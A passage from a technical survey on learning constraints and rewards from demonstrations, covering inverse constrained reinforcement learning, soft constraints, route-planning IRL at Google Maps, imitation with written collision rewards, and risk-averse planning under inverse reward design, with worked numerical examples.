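Checking every candidate is impractical when the state is a long list of continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues replace the candidates with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. Multiplying the outputs along a trajectory shows whether the whole trajectory is permitted. The gradient has a familiar form:

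average gradient of log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − the same average over the agent's own trajectories.

The update raises ζ where the demonstrators went and lowers it where only the agent goes. Between updates, the agent trains to collect the nominal reward while keeping its expected violations below a small limit. A multiplier λ on the violations grows while the agent exceeds the limit. Another term pushes ζ towards 1, so the network forbids as little as possible. Anwar and colleagues call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

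The researchers tested ICRL on the simulated half-cheetah and ant, whose rewards depend on how far they move. Moving backwards is easier for both, so the researchers forbade positions more than 3 units behind the origin. Agents trained with ICRL matched the expert, as did agents trained with a version of GAIL that was also given the nominal reward.

The two methods differed when the researchers transferred the ant's constraint to two new agents, a point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 and an ant with two disabled legs. Only the agents with ICRL's constraint reached the expert's level. Agents with the GAIL version's constraint never entered the forbidden area, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, apparently because the GAIL version had forbidden too much.

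In these tests, the nominal reward alone would have sent the robots into the forbidden area. If moving forwards had been easier, the expert's absence from that area would have been much weaker evidence of a constraint.

The inference also doesn't separate what the demonstrator refused to do from what the demonstrator was unable to do. LfCD-GRIP aims to avoid copying limits that come from inability.

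### Soft constraints

A hard constraint allows no exceptions. In the earlier room with the 8-step detour, a person with a water penalty of 10 still drives through the water about once in 400 trips. If the data includes even one such trip, Scobee and Sastry's program discards water as a candidate constraint.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn a penalty instead:

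new reward = nominal reward − penalty

The penalty is a weighted sum of features, and the program fits its weights by matching feature counts as before. This is maximum-entropy IRL with part of the reward already known. The method uses the causal version, so it can also handle actions with random outcomes.

Glazier and colleagues compared their method with Scobee and Sastry's on the same 9 by 9 grid. They converted each penalty into a probability that the constraint was real and counted anything above 0.6 as forbidden. Their method did about as well or better.

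They also generated random grids with six blue, six green and six constrained cells. A straight move carried a penalty of 4, every violation carried a penalty of 50, and 10% of actions failed and produced a random move. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations. With the most favourable setting for counting them, the method almost never added one, even from small sets.

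These constraints were not very soft, since violating one carried the same penalty as 12.5 straight moves. On a grid of this size, the demonstrators would rarely have chosen to violate one, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method measures a penalty that people sometimes accept.

In another test, the program learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and used them as the starting point on a second grid, where the colours and constrained cells had moved. On average over 50 random grids, it learned faster and reached a higher reward than a program that started from scratch. Both programs also received 50 demonstrations on the new grid, so the old penalties only had to supplement that evidence.

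### When the demonstrator can't see the whole room

All these methods assume that the demonstrator knew about the shorter route. A person in an unfamiliar building may walk into a dead end and turn back. These methods would infer that something blocked every shorter route, including those the person never saw.

In *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) model a demonstrator who can see in every direction but not through obstacles. The demonstrator follows the shortest path around the obstacles seen so far and replans as new ones come into view. Given a recorded path and a new path for a robot, their program searches for an arrangement of obstacles that explains the recorded path and leaves the new one free. If it finds one, the new path is possibly safe. If it proves that none exists, the new path is certainly unsafe.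 Otherwise, the new path's safety is undecided.

In a simulated house, the researchers ran this test on 100 candidate paths at a time and repeated it 50 times. On average it gave:

| Answer | Paths out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Certainly unsafe | 64.04 |
| Undecided | 22.40 |
| Possibly safe | 13.56 |
| Possibly safe, and safe in the real house | 4.68 |

One demonstration was therefore enough to reject most of the candidates, but only about a third of the "possibly safe" paths were safe. Knuth and colleagues suggest that the robot try such a path and back up if something blocks it, which works when the obstacle is a wall but not when it is a staircase the robot could fall down.

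They also reconstructed obstacles from the path of a simulated scouting robot by sampling many layouts consistent with that path. Paths planned to avoid as many of the sampled obstacles as possible became safer with more samples. The search ran for 10 hours, and the first layout took 20 minutes to find.

The method assumes that every obstacle touches a point where the demonstrated path turns. The researchers need this assumption to prove that their full search will eventually find a suitable layout if one exists. But it also means that no layout can include an obstacle the demonstrator never had to go around.

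### Whether a separate constraint is necessary

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that ICRL makes the problem harder than it has to be. It has to find a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy, where λ and c appear only in the combination

nominal reward − λc.

If the program can scale c by any positive number, λ is redundant, because 5 times a permitted cost function is another permitted cost function. Dropping λ leaves ordinary IRL with a known reward and a learned penalty, much like the soft-constraint method.

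They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on the robot's position, using five training runs per robot. Their basic version of IRL violated the constraints less often than an existing implementation of ICRL on most of the statistics they used. An improved version also collected significantly more reward before the first violation. Among other changes, it penalised assigning any cost to states the expert had visited.

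Unsafe demonstrations didn't reverse the result. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah's demonstrations contained violations, both methods kept violations near zero, and the improved IRL collected significantly more reward only at 20%. Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that IRL is always better. They note that results varied a lot between runs and that the two programs also used different algorithms to train the policy.

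Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replied with a theoretical comparison. They agree that the simpler method is more efficient. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for ICRL by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. (A comparison of upper bounds doesn't prove that ICRL always needs more.)

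They object that a learned penalty may not transfer to new settings. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the program has learned a penalty of 5 for wet tiles. The robot stays dry when the wet route saves two steps, but in a new room where the wet route saves 12, it will drive through the water. A different nominal reward can also outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint on wet tiles holds in both cases because no amount of reward can offset a violation.

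Hugessen and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They say that a program can learn the cost function with ordinary IRL and then enforce it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. The choice of learning method therefore seems less important for transfer than whether the engineer later treats the result as a penalty to weigh against other goals or as a limit. A limit has a drawback, since the robot will take a 200-step detour around a shallow puddle and has no permitted plan if every route is wet.

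### Research in 2025 and 2026

Transfer to new environments remains the least developed part of the field. Yue and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most studies had tested inferred constraints only in the environment where the program learned them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics as the main applications.

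The learned constraint may also differ from what the designer expects. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies it as the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. For a fast robot, this includes dry floor too close to the water for the robot to stop in time. A robot with better brakes would need a smaller forbidden area, so even a correctly learned constraint can be wrong for another robot.

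*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the states an expert visits from those a reward-seeking agent visits. The classifier is a step towards a function that can keep a controller out of unsafe states. The work builds on a method for learning one constraint from several tasks, which can help because people with different goals head towards different places.

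*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) says existing methods may still need many demonstrations. It proposes a method that actively seeks informative demonstrations, and its tests include a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints.

Other work changes what the program learns. *ILCL* (2025) infers logical rules about time, such as doing one thing before another, which a list of forbidden tiles can't express. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines reward and estimated safety in a single value for each action, to balance caution against high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. The most recent paper, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), avoids the need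 for unsafe examples, which matters for hazards such as staircases.

### The forbidden route has to be attractive

Constraint inference compares what people did with what the nominal reward predicts. In the earlier rooms with two routes and a reward of −1 per step, if the wet route is two steps shorter, forbidding water removes 88% of the probability and makes four dry trips about 5,000 times as likely. If the wet route leads through a far corner and is ten steps longer, forbidding water removes only 0.0045%. This lowers the KL divergence by 0.000045, well below the threshold of 0.1, and more trips of the same kind don't change that reduction. In a room without water, the constraint removes no probability.

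The limit is stricter when the expert never makes mistakes. Under Yue and colleagues' definition, a cost function must add cost to an action only if the expert didn't take it and it would have earned more than the expert's choice. Entering the puddle in the corner would have earned no more, so the puddle counts as ordinary floor.

Glazier and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. If no reasonable path goes near a group of blocked cells, they write, the program would never find them. Like Scobee and Sastry, they therefore counted false constraints in their experiments but not missed ones. That makes sense when comparing algorithms on the same demonstrations, but a robot that starts from a new door can drive into a missed constraint, which the scores don't count.

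## Adding hand-written terms and acting cautiously

A designer who knows that water ruins motors can write that knowledge down and combine it with what the robot learned from demonstrations, without waiting for a demonstration that shows it.

### Combining a learned reward with written rules

The simplest way is to subtract a penalty:

total reward = learned reward − c × number of collisions

The designer chooses c. A penalty on length has the same form, with metres in place of collisions.

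A hard limit turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected learned reward among those that satisfy

expected total cost ≤ k.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) set up the transfer problem with a cost budget, k, that someone has written down. Their program has demonstrations from one environment and must do well in another without exceeding k. If each wet tile costs 1, setting k to 0 forbids water completely, and setting it to 0.01 allows one wet tile per hundred trips on average. They discount the cost, so a wet tile late in the trip uses up less of the budget than an early one.

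The designer can also leave obstacles to the planner:

chosen route = the route with the highest learned reward among those the planner accepts

The doorway robot that Kathuria and colleagues described in 2025 worked roughly this way, since a standard collision-avoidance controller turned its planned path into movements.

All three methods add the written knowledge after learning. The alternative is to fix the known terms first and learn only the remainder:

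R(τ) = R_known(τ) + w·f(τ)

The gradient for w has the same form as before, but the predicted feature counts now depend on the known terms too. Constraint inference also started from a nominal reward, but here the known part can also include penalties, and the learned part can include preferences.

### When a collision penalty is too small

Suppose a vase stands on the robot's route and going round it adds 4 m. The designer has learned a reward from demonstrations and added a hand-written penalty of 10 for a collision. If the learned reward subtracts 3 per metre, the detour reduces the total reward by 12, which is more than the collision penalty, so the robot knocks the vase over. At 1 per metre, the detour reduces it by only 4 and the robot goes round.

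Under the maximum-entropy model, the rate per metre depends on how consistently the demonstrator chose the shorter route. If two routes differ by 1 m, a person who takes the shorter one 95% of the time has a rate of log(0.95/0.05), or about 3 per metre, and a person who takes it 73% of the time has a rate of about 1. The two rewards would produce the same routes without the vase, but the same penalty protects the vase only if the robot learned from the less consistent demonstrator.

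The programmer's settings also affect the scale. Penalizing large weights or assuming a larger β shrinks it. If the program assumes a perfect demonstrator, the data don't determine the scale, so the programmer has to set it by convention. Kim and colleagues use rewards that add up to 1. They note that anyone who uses another scale has to change the limits on how imperfect each demonstrator is in proportion. On their scale, a penalty of 10 in the robot's room would effectively be a ban, because it would be 4,000 times the average reward.

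One fix is to state the penalty in metres. If avoiding the vase justifies a detour of up to 50 m, the penalty should be 150 at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one. A hard limit avoids the problem because it rules out violations however the learned reward is scaled.

Adding a penalty afterwards can also count the same collision twice. Suppose the consistent driver met the vase during the demonstrations and took the 4 m detour 95% of the time. The learned reward then already includes a penalty of about 15 for hitting the vase, which justifies detours of up to 5 m. If the designer subtracts another 10, the robot will accept detours of up to about 8 m, which is farther than the driver would go to avoid the vase.

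If the penalty of 10 were in place during learning, and the remainder included a weight on collisions, the program would learn only the missing 5. The total would be 15 whatever number the designer started with, which solves both the scale problem and the double counting. But this works only if some possible trip in the training room could hit a vase. Otherwise the demonstrations can't correct the penalty. The program learns 3 per metre as before, the penalty stays at 10, and the robot still knocks the vase over.

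### Learned costs in a motion planner

In *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, Byravan, Montfort and colleagues combined a learned cost with a planner for a seven-joint robot arm. Four people each gave 16 demonstrations per task, with different obstacles, start positions and goal positions. The three tasks were to approach an object from the right, to approach one from the left, and to carry a full can without spilling it.

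The program built a graph of 210,000 arm positions and used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a cost function over 95 features, many of them distances to objects. It then found a path through the graph and smoothed it into a movement. Some things that take a lot of computation, such as strict collision checks with certain obstacles, were deliberately left out of the model. Because the model gives a distribution over trajectories, the robot can draw many samples and discard those that break an omitted rule. If one sample in twenty passes the check, the robot needs twenty draws on average to find one that does.

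Byravan and colleagues trained on 70% of the demonstrations and tested on the rest, and also on scenes with randomly placed boxes.

| Task | Test scenes | Free of collisions | Did the task properly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach from the right | Withheld | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| | Random | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Approach from the left | Withheld | 98% | 91% | 88% |
| | Random | 90% | 93% | 86% |
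| Carry the can | Withheld | 92% | 70% | 66% |
| | Random | 95% | 58% | 58% |

The arm avoided obstacles about equally well in all three tasks, including in new arrangements. This is good evidence for a cost function based on distances to objects, since those distances mean the same thing wherever the boxes stand. The can task was harder because the graph was too coarse to represent small tilts of the hand. Sampling many paths and smoothing them raised success on the withheld scenes from 45% to 66%, but the planner still can't choose a level movement when none of the candidate paths is level.

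### Learning what travel time leaves out

In route planning for drivers, people already know most of the reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) starts from the predicted travel time of each road segment plus hand-tuned penalties, such as those for u-turns and unpaved roads. Forbidden turns have a reward of minus infinity. The program then learns from 110 million recorded trips.

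The best version has two learned parts. The first is a small neural network that computes a reward from features such as distance, road type and speed limit. It starts within 2% of the hand-written reward and can then move away from it. The second is a separate correction for every road segment in the world. These corrections start at zero, and a penalty keeps them there unless the trips give evidence for a change.

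The measure of accuracy was how often the best route under the reward matched the driver's route exactly:

| Reward | Cars, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities | Cars, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Travel time and written penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Learned from road features | 46.3% | 50.0% | not tested |
| Learned, with segment corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

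The written penalties helped for cars but made exact matches slightly rarer for mopeds and scooters, so even a sensible list of penalties can suit one kind of traveller and not another. (The overlap with the riders' routes did improve a little.)

About half of the improvement for cars over the written reward required the segment corrections, which can't transfer from one street to another. On a street that nobody has driven, the correction stays at zero, and the reward depends only on travel time, the written penalties and whatever the network learned about roads in general. That is a much better default than the one in the dry room, where an untested weight of zero meant that water had no effect on the reward.

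Travel time also differs between almost any two routes, so it can serve as a unit. If each minute carries a penalty of 1, a learned penalty of 3 for a u-turn means drivers would drive three extra minutes to avoid one. A separate number then describes how consistently drivers follow the reward, and the Google team tried several values for it.

Some of the largest corrections fixed errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-written reward sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The program learned a large positive correction for the gated segment. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the program learned a large negative correction. Both corrections depended on a great many trips past the same gate or posts. With only four demonstrations from elsewhere in Nottingham, the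 planner would still have treated the gate as closed.

### Adding collision rewards to imitation

Self-driving cars have the opposite shortage. Recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful, but near-collisions are rare in them. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on a mixture of imitation and a short written reward. They used the demonstrations to copy actions and not to infer a reward, but the problem of combining the two is much the same. The policy π maximises

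expected discounted reward + λ × average log π(a|s) over the demonstrations,

where λ sets the importance of imitation. In familiar situations both terms guide the car. In unfamiliar ones the demonstrations have little to offer and the written reward dominates.

That reward has two parts. With d as the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the collision part is

min(d − 1, 0),

so a gap of 0.4 m gives −0.6 and any gap over 1 m gives 0. The off-road part starts to fall when the car is within 1 m of the road's edge and reaches its minimum of −2 when the car is 1 m beyond it. Lu and colleagues found that these graded rewards led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

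The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The results below are for policies trained on the 10% of situations that a classifier rated most dangerous. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within a segment of about ten seconds, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all situations | Progress |
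|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Written reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and written reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest situations, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Over all situations it did no better, and the car covered noticeably less of the route, partly because the written reward had no term for progress. Adding a small one restored much of the lost distance without much harm to safety, but a large one made driving worse. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to set the balance between imitation and reward by trial, and they suggest making safety an explicit constraint in future.

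They also sorted 40 failures of each kind of policy by cause. In the simulator, the combined policy clipped other objects 8 times, compared with 16 for the imitation policy, and left the road twice, compared with 8. But it collided 7 times after straying into another lane or merging badly, which the imitation policy never did. The written reward covered distance to vehicles and to the road's edge but not lanes. In another 15 of its failures, compared with 6 for the imitation policy, a simulated car drove into it after it departed from the recorded path. The simulated cars replayed recordings and couldn't brake, so some of those collisions might not happen on a real road.

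### A written reward as evidence

As the lanes show, a designer can only write penalties for problems that come to mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants only in the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight into it.

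Write w̃ for the weights Alice wrote and w* for the ones she truly wants. The model assumes that she is likely to write w̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by w*:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

φ̃ holds the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

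P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the likelihood and keeps its prior distribution, as the water weight did in the dry room.

The method closely resembles IRL. Computing Z exactly takes a lot of computation, so one of the researchers' approximations replaces it with a sum over trajectories. With this approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from her, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

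This leaves the robot uncertain about lava, but uncertainty alone doesn't keep it out. Suppose the program draws three rewards from the distribution, with lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. One route to the target takes 4 steps and crosses one lava tile, while the other takes 8 steps and avoids lava.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
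|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average goes through the lava, just as it would under Alice's original reward. A robot that maximises the worst case goes around. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore plan with

best route = argmax over routes of min over sampled w of w·φ(route).

They also tried taking the minimum reward separately at each step, which is more cautious. Suppose one sampled reward gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. Ignoring step penalties, a route across one tile of each scores 0 under both rewards, but −20 if the planner uses the lower value for each tile. The per-step version kept the robot safe more reliably. The researchers attribute this to the small sample of rewards, which probably contains a bad value for each type of terrain but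 may not contain a single reward that is bad for all of them.

Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning can change its choice when a constant is added to all of one reward's values. Suppose reward A gives two routes 10 and 0, and reward B gives them 3 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 0, so the robot takes the first route. If 20 is added to both of A's values, A still prefers the first route by 10, but the worst cases become 3 and 4, and the robot takes the second. The planner therefore needs a reference point that makes the rewards comparable. One choice is to give the starting state a value of zero under every sampled reward, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Giving a value of zero to the average feature counts from the training environment worked best in their tests. They suspect this was because the training and test maps were so similar.

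In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. When the robot had a feature for lava, the method reliably avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and instead received 50 numbers for each tile. Many weightings of those numbers give similar values to dirt, grass and the target but different values to lava, so worst-case planning still kept the robot away from lava. The method did less well when a classifier first labelled every tile as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before planning began.

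### How much caution to apply

The same planning works for a distribution of rewards learned from demonstrations, such as the one Bayesian IRL produces. Using only the worst sampled reward is an extreme choice, though, because one strange sample can decide the route. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of the sampled rewards. With λ between 0 and 1, the planner maximises

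λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return under the worst 10% of rewards,

or another percentage that the user prefers.

Suppose one sampled reward in ten has a penalty of 10 for water and the others have none. A 4-step route through one wet tile then has an average return of −5 over all the rewards and −14 over the worst tenth. The 8-step dry route scores −8 on both measures. With λ at 0.5, the wet route scores −9.5, so the robot takes the dry route. With λ at 0.8, the wet route scores −6.8 and the robot takes it. The choice switches at λ = 2/3. If only one reward in a hundred penalised water, the wet route would score between −5 and −4.1, depending on λ. The robot would then take the wet route at every setting, while a worst-case planner would still take the dry route because of that one reward.

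The paper reports that its method performed better overall than a worst-case method or one that ignored risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, which a real robot arm needs.

Another option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward of each tile. In the lava example, the variance of the lava weight is about 67. A multiplier of 0.1 deducts 6.7, and the robot goes around the lava. A multiplier of 0.05 deducts 3.3, and it goes through. This brings back the scale problem in a worse form. If the whole learned reward triples, the reward lost by taking the detour also triples, but the variance becomes nine times as large, so the robot becomes more cautious without any new information about lava.

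Lazzati and Metelli describe a worst-case method that compares each policy's return with the best possible return under the same reward. Adding 20 to all of reward A's values changes both returns by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't need a separate reference point. They object that the method can be too conservative and hard to compute, and works only if someone limits the size of the rewards. Without a limit, the worst case is infinitely bad for every policy.

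The limit on the weights also affects safety. With weights between −1 and 1, the penalty for a lava tile is at most 1, while the penalty for the detour in the example is 4, so even a worst-case planner drives through the lava. A cautious robot avoids lava only if its designer allowed for an unfamiliar floor being very bad. With inverse reward design, the designer doesn't have to think of lava, but must choose features and a prior that can represent a severe penalty for it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of terrain described only by its colour, where probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue comes close to the true reward.

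### When caution gets in the way

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids harmless and useful things. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors concede that their robot would steer clear of "a giant pot of gold". Suppose someone lays new carpet across the robot's whole room, so that every route to the dock crosses at least eight carpet tiles. With a sampled carpet weight of −10, the worst-case reward for any trip drops by at least 80. If the dock is worth 50 and staying at the door is worth 0, the robot never leaves the door.

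An overly broad hard limit can fail in the same way, but an engineer can read and correct it. It is harder to see why a cautious planner has stopped, because the cause is a sampled reward, not a rule that someone wrote.

Asking a person is often better than driving on or staying put. *Inverse Reward Design* anticipates follow-up questions to the designer, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the idea by having a person compare candidate rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the questions to new environments. The robot collects a batch of environments it has encountered, which may contain new features, and asks which candidate reward works best in each. It plans cautiously until it gets answers. In tests on 12 by 12 grids, the method adapted quickly to new features. Liampas lists "blindness to success" as a limitation, meaning that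 the cautious planner can pass up good outcomes.

For the carpet, a single answer would be enough. Once a person has confirmed that it is safe, the carpet's reward weight is close to zero in every sample, and the robot drives to the dock. But the robot has to detect that the carpet is new, because it will cross without asking if its sensors register the carpet, or a puddle, as ordinary floor.
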